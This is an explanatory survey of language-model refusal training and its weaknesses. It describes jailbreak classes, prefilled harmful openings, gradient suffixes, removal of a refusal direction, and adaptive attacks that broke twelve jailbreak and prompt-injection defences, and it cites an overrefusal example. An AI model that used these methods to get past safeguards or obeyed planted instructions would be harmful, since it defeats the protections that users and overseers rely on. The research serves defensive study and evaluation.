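# Refusal and safe completion under attack: how language model safeguards are trained, layered and tested against strategic users

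## What it means for refusal to hold against a strategic user

In AI safety, a refusal is a response in which a language model declines a request. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train their models to refuse requests for help with, say, making a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's computers, and they put further checks around the model in case the training fails. Both the training and the checks are called safeguards. Some people give up when they are refused, but a strategic user, who may be a person or a program acting for one, observes how the system responds and changes approach to get the disallowed help. Safeguards that stop nearly everyone who asks once may stop hardly anyone who keeps trying, so the claim that refusal "works" means little without a description of the user.

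### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network that computes probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a prompt $c$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability $p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},c)$. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the software always picks the most likely token ("greedy" decoding), the same prompt gives the same answer. More commonly, it draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. A prompt then has a distribution of possible answers, in which a harmful one may have a probability of one in three or one in a million.

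The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes the stages in which developers shape these probabilities. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples, including any hazardous chemistry or virology the developer did not filter out. Post-training then adjusts the model through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and the model is trained to make highly rated kinds more probable. Safety training is the part of this work that teaches the model which help to give and which to withhold. The developer's safety policy, its written rules on what the system may produce, determines which outputs earn a good rating. A refusal earns one when the request is plainly harmful. When a request is dual-use, meaning that its answer could serve legitimate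 or harmful ends, the output that earns a good rating may be a safe completion, which helps as far as the policy allows and withholds the rest.

Safety training of this kind makes harmful answers rare but does not necessarily eliminate them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the behavior it observed as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a system's safeguards, and many jailbreaks work by using a prompt for which the suppression is weaker. Known classes include role-play, false claims of authority, ciphers, little-used languages, and splitting one harmful task into harmless-looking parts. Jailbreaks differ from prompt injections, in which a third party plants text that makes the system act against its user.

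Defenders worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares such a technique to a recipe. A serious harmful project takes many exchanges with the model, so a trick that works on only one question is of little use.

### Average behaviour and worst-case behaviour

One can judge refusal by how the system behaves on ordinary prompts. Let $D$ be the distribution of prompts that users actually send, $y$ the system's response, and $h(y;c)$ a criterion that equals 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Average risk is then

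$$\bar{R} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\big[\Pr(h(y;c)=1)\big].$$

This number is sensible for a company to track but easy to measure badly, because testers often sample one answer per prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download, run and change). With a single greedy answer per request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4, both from 2024, looked nearly alike, giving harmful answers to 1.6% and 1.0% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Phi-4 27.1%.

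A large service receives enough traffic for rare outputs to appear even when nobody deliberately repeats a request thousands of times. A million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, yield one such output a day on average. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest per-request risks in a sample grow predictably with the number of requests. They used this pattern to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested.

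A strategic user does not draw prompts from $D$. Such a user looks for the prompt, or the sequence of prompts, that works best, and the matching standard replaces the average with a maximum:

$$R(S,b) = \max_{a \,\in\, \mathcal{A}(b)} \Pr\big[H(S,a)=1\big].$$

Here $S$ is the system under attack, including the model and everything its operator has put around it. The budget $b$ limits the attacker's attempts, money, computing, hours of skilled work and accounts. $\mathcal{A}(b)$ is the set of all attacks possible within that budget, given the attacker's access. Each attack $a$ is a whole strategy, including rules for what to try after a block, so it may contain thousands of messages. $H(S,a)$ equals 1 if the attack obtains a harmful output at any point. The probability accounts for randomness in both the system's answers and the attacker's choices. Refusal holds at budget $b$ if $R(S,b)$ is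 low enough for the harm in question, with a lower threshold for nerve agents than for insults.

Because the formula includes the budget, simply repeating a request counts as an attack. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.01$, this is 1% after one attempt and about 60% after 90. Real attempts are rarely independent, and a user who learns from each failure should succeed more often than this.

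Nobody can compute the maximum. In earlier work on attacks against image classifiers, researchers could bound the attacker, for instance by letting each pixel change by at most 8/255. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, observes that for language models any text may be an attack, and even "harmful" is hard to define formally. A test therefore gives only a lower bound on $R(S,b)$. It can prove that a defence fails but not that it holds, because an untried attack might succeed. The bound is most informative when the testers use adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence.

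Researchers disagree about how much the attacker's budget should matter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) judge a defence against the strongest adaptive attacker, with no artificial limit on compute, and give little credit to a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of a work factor from classical security, meaning the effort an adversary must spend to break in, and argue that defenders should aim to make it more than realistic attackers can manage. Keeping $b$ as a variable accommodates both views, since Nasr and colleagues focus on the high-budget end of the curve and Ehghaghi and colleagues consider all of it. A company releasing a model probably learns more from the whole curve, because actual attackers run out of time and money. But the curve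 is informative only if the attacks used to measure it are strong, so Nasr and colleagues are right to insist on strong attacks.

### What the attacker has and what the defender controls

The set $\mathcal{A}(b)$ depends on access as much as on money. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. In the first, the attacker sees only the generated text. In the second, the attacker also sees the model's output scores, such as token probabilities. In the third, the attacker has the model itself, including its parameters and internal states. A somewhat finer division is useful for deployed products, and an attacker may have several of these kinds of access at once.

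| What the user has | What it adds | What the defender still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chat access | Rewording, long conversations, repeated requests | Training, filters, monitoring, bans |
| API access (use through a program) | Automation, standing instructions to the model, sometimes output scores or fine-tuning | The same, plus limits on volume and on who may connect |
| Feedback on blocks | A signal after each attempt, which a search program can use to improve the next | How much a block reveals, and how soon |
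| Many accounts | Attempts that continue after a ban; one task in unconnected pieces | Identity checks, links between accounts |
| The weights | Gradients, retraining, unlimited private attempts | Only what training has left in the model |

Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also lists control over the training set and source code among attackers' capabilities. Someone who only uses a finished product normally controls neither.

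The levels of access overlap, because a user with only chat access can download another model, develop an attack on it in private and then use it on the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this with short strings of text that a gradient search had produced on another model. The strings worked on 15% of the test's harmful behaviours when the researchers tried them on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed system. That rate is modest, but the attack did not require the target's weights.

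The defender can train the model, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor users over time, and decide who gets access to what. Only training changes the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, the system users interact with, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

Suppose a user hides a request for a chemical weapon in the draft of a novel, and the model treats it as fiction and starts to write out the synthesis. A guard classifier, a separate model that labels text as allowed or disallowed, checks the draft answer and blocks it, so the user sees an error message instead. A test of the model alone would count this as a successful jailbreak because the model complied, even though the system kept the synthesis from the user. The attempt may also be recorded against the user's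 account, which makes the next one harder.

The parts can also undermine each other. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, notes that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands a language or an encoding that a weaker monitor cannot read. In that case, making the model more capable makes the whole system less safe, and testing either part alone would not reveal the problem. Robustness is therefore a property of a particular version of the deployed system. Rando and colleagues complain that outsiders often cannot tell which version they are testing, because companies update closed systems silently. Once users have the weights, they can remove the filters and leave only the model.

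### Shift that nobody intends and shift that a user seeks out

Safety training covers a finite sample of prompts, and after release the model receives others, a mismatch that machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. Much of this shift occurs without anyone trying to bypass the safeguards. A user may write in a language that was scarce in the training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites findings that chatbots are then more likely to take harmful actions. A conversation may run to hundreds of turns when safety training consisted mostly of short ones. An agent, a model that works through a task with tools such as a browser or a file system, may encounter a harmful instruction in the middle of a job, in a form very unlike a user's question. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request, without intending to bypass safeguards, could change the probability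 of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

A strategic user searches for the same weak spots on purpose. Some people write in Swahili because it is their first language and others to disguise a request, and the model receives similar text from both. Under unintended shift, a weak spot adds to risk in proportion to how often users reach it, so a developer can lower average risk by collecting more data from the languages and tasks that users bring. Under deliberate shift, even a weak spot that is rare in ordinary traffic matters if an attacker can find it within budget. Repairing the hundred most common failures may therefore leave $R(S,b)$ unchanged, because the attacker can move on to another.

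### Attack success, false refusal and the attacker's cost

The attack success rate is the usual estimate of how often safeguards fail. In the form that Nguyen and colleagues write out, a tester takes $n$ harmful goals, allows up to $K$ responses for each, and counts a goal as met if any response passes a judge:

$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some response to goal } i \text{ within } K \text{ tries passes the judge}\big].$$

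*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) stresses that attack success rate is the share of goals an attack achieves, not the share of attempts that succeed. The paper re-examines a 2023 comparison in which one attack on Llama 2 scored 89% and another 31%. The first had 392 tries at each goal and the second had one. With 392 independent tries, an attack that has a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

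An attack's measured success depends just as much on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into little-used languages on three small open-weight models. A judge that checked only that refusal phrases were absent counted 96.0% of goals as met, while a language model that also graded how specific and convincing the answers were counted 2.7%. On one of the models, 31 of 50 selected answers had only translated the request back into English. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the goals, the number of tries and the judge.

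The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses or blocks. Evaluations must report it alongside the attack success rate, since a system that refuses everything stops every attack but, as Rando and colleagues point out, is useless. The attack success rate estimates the most an adversary can achieve, while the false refusal rate is an average over ordinary users' requests. With a false refusal rate of 1%, a system that receives a million legitimate requests a day turns away ten thousand of them.

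Testers sometimes count acceptable answers as safeguard failures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the set's ten prompts on political activities. A model that answers the other nine may well be behaving as intended, but the benchmark counts those answers as successful attacks.

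The attacker's effort is the budget at which $R(S,b)$ crosses a chosen success threshold. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine two models that receive a request for a defamatory article. One complies on the first try and the other on the tenth. With a limit of ten tries, both have an attack success rate of 100%, though the second takes ten times as many tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes reporting the predicted number of attempts an attack needs to achieve a given share of its goals, such as 90%.

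Counting attempts is a crude way to measure an attacker's effort, because some attempts take far more computation than others. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count computing operations. Against the final version of Tulu 3, an open-weight model from 2024, a gradient search used about 504 trillion operations per prompt before it succeeded on half of the harmful behaviours. Choosing at random from eight ready-made templates reached the same success rate with about 26 trillion. A defender who tested only the gradient search would have overestimated the computation an attacker needs by a factor of nearly twenty.

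For systems that run on a company's own servers, testers more often measure expert time or money. The UK AI Security Institute needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one leading system, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Davies, who works there, calls time to break "a pretty rough metric" because it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measure the cost in dollars in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the goals in at least one domain, and in July 2026 they estimated that finding one for xAI's Grok 4.5 by automated random search cost about $58. They also note that if several systems can give the same dangerous help, an attacker only has to break the cheapest one.

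## Why trained refusals give way

A model that refuses a plainly worded request may comply when the same request is written in code or comes with rules about how to write the answer. Some researchers attribute this to what developers train models to do. Others have measured which parts of an answer change with safety training, or looked for refusal in the model's internal activity.

### Competing objectives and uneven coverage

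*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023), the best-known account, proposes two reasons why trained refusals fail. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay within a safety policy, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two aims against the third. The second is "mismatched generalisation". Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

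They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, both leading systems at the time, on 32 harmful requests. The requests came from the two companies' own red teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses). When asked directly, GPT-4 answered one request and Claude answered none.

To test whether objectives compete, Wei and colleagues changed one element of an attack at a time. When a prompt told GPT-4 to open its answer with an agreeable phrase, it answered 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the phrase was replaced by a neutral greeting. When the prompt set writing rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, GPT-4 answered 25%, and when those rules were reversed, it answered none. The sample was only 32 requests, so 22% is seven answers, and the agreeable opening never worked on Claude. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if objectives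 compete.

The clearest evidence for mismatched generalisation came from requests written in a standard computer encoding. The most effective version of this attack worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 38% of those to Claude, but only 3% of those to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not make sense of the encoded text. Greater capability had made the stronger models vulnerable to an attack that their safety training did not cover.

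Combining techniques was far more effective. The best combination succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% to Claude, and for every request, at least one of the 28 attacks worked on each model. Claude even refused a harmless request posed as role-play. It withstood all the role-play attacks, apparently because Anthropic had trained against them, but this did not protect it from the other attacks.

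Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. They pointed to the objective behind InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4's training built. In simplified form, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(c,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}\big)\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p_\theta(z)\big].$$

Here $s(c,y)$ is the rating of answer $y$ to prompt $c$, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and $z$ is ordinary pre-training text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. The second term penalises the model for moving away from the base model, and the third rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. Even safety training therefore trades safety off against the model's old behaviour, at any model size.

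The companies did not publish their training data, so Wei and colleagues could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, by showing that attacks based on those hypotheses worked. Researchers still use the two categories. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from both and tests the second by combining techniques that a model can withstand individually.

### Safety training that reaches only the first few tokens

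Wei and colleagues suspected that once an answer has begun, pre-training favours continuing it over an abrupt reversal. A year later Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much safety training changes a model at each position in an answer. They took 330 harmful instructions and used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each. They then fed these answers, token by token, to two versions of the same model: the base version, fresh from pre-training, and the chat version, which had also been through safety training. At each position $k$ they computed

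$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid c, u_{<k}) \,\big\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid c, u_{<k})\big),$$

where $u_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, open-weight models with about seven billion parameters, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

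An extreme case shows why ordinary tests miss the problem. Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0, but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The whole answer then has probability $0 \times 1 = 0$, so the model looks perfectly safe. But an attacker who can start the response with that token will get the rest of the answer.

Real models came close to this. Base Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its answer with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A base model can therefore get most of a chat model's apparent safety just by starting with a refusal. Conversely, when they fixed the first five tokens of the chat model's answer to be harmful ones, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

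This pattern could come from the example answers used in training, because the people who write them don't normally help for a few sentences and then refuse. It could also come from reinforcement learning, which rates the model's own answers. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful beginnings that training would penalize.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason that applies even when the training data contain long refusals. Given the opening of a refusal, a base model already predicts the rest fairly well. The training signal on the correct next token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token, so the model learns little from predictable tokens. Training mostly changes its predictions for the few tokens that determine whether it refuses or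 complies. The paper's theorem assumes that $p$ approaches 1, but the probabilities measured in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B levelled off at around 0.5, so the theorem supports a tendency without proving that predictions for later tokens stay unchanged. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes a different mechanism with the same effect, in which early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive training signal from many positions at once.

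If shallowness causes the failures, deeper training should reduce them. Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 "safety recovery" examples, each containing a harmful request $c$, a harmful answer $u$ and a refusal $r$. They trained the model to produce the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, by minimising

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid c, u_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid c')\big].$$

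Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was drawn at random from 1 to 100. The second term kept the model's original answers $y'$ to harmless requests $c'$, and $\alpha$ was 0.2. After this training, the divergence from the base model stayed much higher far into harmful answers, and existing attacks became less effective.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
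|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer fixed to be harmful | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix found by gradient search, two test sets | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, two test sets | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

The model's general quality fell slightly, from a 51.8% to a 49.5% win rate in a standard comparison against an older OpenAI model. Attacks that fix the start of an answer almost stopped working, but this is the least surprising result, because the model had trained on almost exactly that situation. Suffix attacks, which change the request instead, still worked nearly one time in five, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to the new training might do better.

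Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, used the same recipe on Llama-3-8B and found that it also worked unevenly. The attack success rate fell from 81.5% to 0.6% when the first ten tokens were fixed, but only from 23.0% to 6.6% for an attack that nests the request inside layers of fiction.

Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth is quite the right target. They found that a short harmful passage inserted partway through a refusal can turn the continuation harmful, even after a long, proper refusal opening. In their view, a model needs to be able to recover at any point. This weakness matters to defenders mainly where users can edit or pre-write part of the model's answer, which anyone running an open-weight model can do and some commercial interfaces have allowed.

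Shallowness also seems to depend on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged training with standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text at token positions 20 to 100, averaged over three models, was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment before its decision, and the largest changes from training occur around that decision instead of at the first token.

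### A narrow control inside the network

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which successive layers update. The list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is a particular pattern of change across the numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal. They compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and tested whether the difference caused refusal or merely accompanied it.

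The component did cause refusal. Suppressing it made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refuse far fewer and produce unsafe answers. When the component was added, they refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The models otherwise kept working. For the largest model in each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Safety training had left the models' knowledge in place and added a rather narrow control on its use. People who download a model can exploit this to remove refusal entirely.

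Removing a single direction can stop a model from refusing, but this doesn't show that the model recognises harm through that direction alone. Arditi and colleagues say that the meaning of the direction is unclear, and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Refusal also did not always depend on this direction alone. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without its standing safety instructions, but to only 22.6% with them.

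A user who can only type prompts may also be able to suppress the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues studied a suffix that defeats refusal in the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The suffix reduced activity along that direction to roughly the level of a harmless request. The network components that contributed most to the direction normally drew on the harmful instruction, but they shifted to the suffix when it was present. This was one suffix on one small model, so it shows a possible mechanism but doesn't establish how jailbreaks work in general.

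Later work found more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions with gradients instead of relying on averages, in three model families with up to 14 billion parameters. They found whole cones of them. A cone here contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions $b_i$ with non-negative weights:

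$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

Every direction in such a cone can influence refusal. The cones had up to five dimensions, but the higher-dimensional ones contained more directions with weak effects.

Perpendicular directions might still be parts of one mechanism, since later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing one direction changed how strongly a perpendicular one appeared in later layers. They then applied a stricter test, requiring that suppressing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer, and still found several directions that affected refusal. They also produced suffixes that weakened one of these independent directions and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so these directions also matter for attacks made through the prompt.

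Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) partly reconcile the two pictures in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They extracted directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model cannot perform. The directions differed considerably, yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect in three models of seven to nine billion parameters, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused. Suppression was more selective. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of the others, such as refusals of unanswerable questions.

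Refusal of harmful requests can therefore be controlled along more than one dimension of a model's activations, but not many. The 14-billion-parameter model in Wollschläger and colleagues' tests has 5,120 activation dimensions, and a five-dimensional cone spans about a thousandth of them. This proportion suggests how small a disturbance can be enough to stop a refusal, although none of these studies measured the share of the network's computation devoted to refusal.

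Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, according to Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026). They found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in the model's activations. *HARC* (2026) also found the two separated in certain layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A monitor that reads activations might therefore catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, though it showed up well only when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn.

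### How reachable harmful text remains

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured how much probability a model that refuses still gives to harmful answers. They define harmful reachability as the total probability of all continuations of length $L$ that a judge $J$ labels harmful:

$$Q_L(c) = \sum_{y_{1:L}\,:\,J(c,\,y_{1:L})=1} p(y_{1:L} \mid c).$$

There are far too many possible continuations to enumerate, so they followed no more than the two most likely tokens at each of eight steps. This gives up to $2^8 = 256$ continuations per prompt. A language model classified each one, and they added up the probabilities of those it labelled harmful.

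On 100 harmful requests, four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters all had an attack success rate of 0% under greedy decoding. But their harmful reachability ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B, with the two Qwen2.5 models at 0.004. Even the lowest figure matters when someone can ask repeatedly, as Angell and colleagues showed by sampling the same Llama model.

Kapoor and colleagues then wrapped the requests in 18 known jailbreak templates and recorded the highest reachability any template produced. It rose to about 0.91 for both Qwen models, 0.78 for Mistral and 0.14 for Llama. Mistral had looked by far the weakest on plain requests, but the Qwen models were weaker under attack, so reachability on plain requests poorly predicts how well a model will resist rewritten ones.

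An eight-token continuation is too short to contain a working recipe, so the judge is mostly deciding whether an answer has started to comply. To check whether the measure predicts full answers, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 completions for each of 540 combinations of request and template, and had a different model judge them. Combinations with higher reachability tended to yield more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 across the four models. Shallow alignment would explain this, because if a model rarely recovers from a bad start, its first few tokens largely determine whether the full answer is harmful.

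### Whether the explanations compete

Many of these findings describe the same failure at different levels. When a prompt asks for an agreeable opening, competing objectives explain why the model writes it, and shallow alignment explains why the model then continues. Inside the network, the signal along the refusal directions could weaken at the same time, and the change would show up in harmful reachability as extra probability on harmful continuations. No study here traced a single attack through all of these levels, but their results don't conflict with this account.

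Shallow alignment accounts less well for mismatched generalisation. It explains why a model fails to recover after a harmful start, but not why an encoded request fails to trigger a refusal in the first place. Recovery training stopped nearly all attacks on the answer's opening but did less against those that disguise or alter the request, which fits this division. Developers probably need both training that covers more kinds of request and training that lets the model stop after a bad start.

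Activations could help distinguish the two failures. If a disguised request produces little internal sign of harm, recognition has failed, and broader training data should help. If the sign is strong but the model still complies, the failure lies between recognition and refusal. *HARC* hypothesizes that this second failure explains some successful jailbreaks, though the cause may well differ between classes of attack.

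Most of this evidence comes from small open-weight models. The token-by-token measurements, recovery training and reachability figures come from models with at most about eight billion parameters, and the refusal cones from models with at most 14 billion. The single-direction result extends to models with 72 billion, but only open ones from 2024 or earlier. Wei and colleagues tested leading commercial systems from 2023, but only from the outside. Outsiders cannot normally access closed systems' activations and full token probabilities, which the other experiments require. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in leading systems. These show that the systems' safeguards can still fail, but not whether they fail for the reasons identified in small models.

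## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test a defence is to run published jailbreaks against it and count the successes, but the people who wrote those jailbreaks had never seen the defence. Nasr and colleagues recount how image-classifier researchers ran into this problem over the past decade. The researchers published many defences against images altered to fool a classifier, and variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke them. Training on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection against new ones, and only training that kept generating fresh attacks against the classifier did better.

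The same thing happened with language models. In 2024, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reported an attack on R2D2, a model trained to withstand one gradient search. A simple random search, adapted to the model, succeeded on every test request, as judged by GPT-4. In 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues broke all eight defences they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with attack success rates above 50%.

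### Twelve defences and the attacks that broke them

The fullest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked 12 recent defences, choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to work. Every attack proposes texts, scores them, keeps the best and revises those, then repeats the process. Some searches were guided by gradients. Others used a language model, which either learned through reinforcement learning to propose texts that scored well or rewrote earlier attempts in an evolutionary search. In a public contest, people did this by hand.

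Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. They tested the other ten against prompt injection, mostly on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the text it reads. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed or weak attack | Adaptive attack |
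|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised against known jailbreaks | 0% | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of planted instructions | 62% | 100% |
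| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of planted instructions | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Classifier that looks for planted instructions | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier that looks for planted instructions | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Classifier that looks for planted instructions | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key | 0% | over 80% |
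| MELON | Runs the agent again on a dummy task and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

Most of these defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, such as 2% for MetaSecAlign. Some numbers in the third column are higher because Nasr and colleagues reran a standard fixed attack themselves, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent in most rows. The third-column figures for RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel come from Willison's transcription of the paper's chart in *Prompt injection* (2025). Data Sentinel's last figure measures how accurately the hijacked model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's.

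The successful attacks show why the defences did not generalise. Prompt sandwiching puts more emphasis on the user's task, so the attacks presented the malicious step as necessary for that task. Attacks on models trained to resist planted instructions often imitated system messages. The classifiers let through text that looked innocuous out of context, and a stricter setting would have blocked more legitimate text. Against MELON, with Llama-3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how the defence worked. Once the attacking model had those details, it found instructions that had no harmful effect during the second run, and success rose to 95%.

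The results for GPT-5 Mini are perhaps the best argument against fixed tests. The standard fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, so a tester using only that attack would have reported a perfect score. Yet the adaptive search broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

Some defences did make attacks harder. PIGuard cut the search's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71% and raised the median number of queries before a success from 13 to 46. But with PIGuard, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Spotlighting cut the success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without a similar drop in completed tasks, though it barely changed the rate against Gemini.

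In the contest, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and each challenge was beaten by at least one of them. Together, the participants succeeded on all 29 scenarios that both they and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% within 800 queries. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of one program. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attempts, so a newer model might close the gap.

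The study cannot show how hard it would be for a real attacker to break these defences. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no limit on computing. They gave the reinforcement-learning attacker the method section of each defence's paper, and they gave the search-based attack the classifiers' confidence scores, which a company can hide. They mostly attacked one defence at a time on benchmark tasks, where no one could ban the attacker's account. They report that their attacks also got past several detectors at once, but this falls well short of testing a deployed system. Bounty contests on companies' own classifiers come closer. The percentages also can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence faced its own benchmark and attack.

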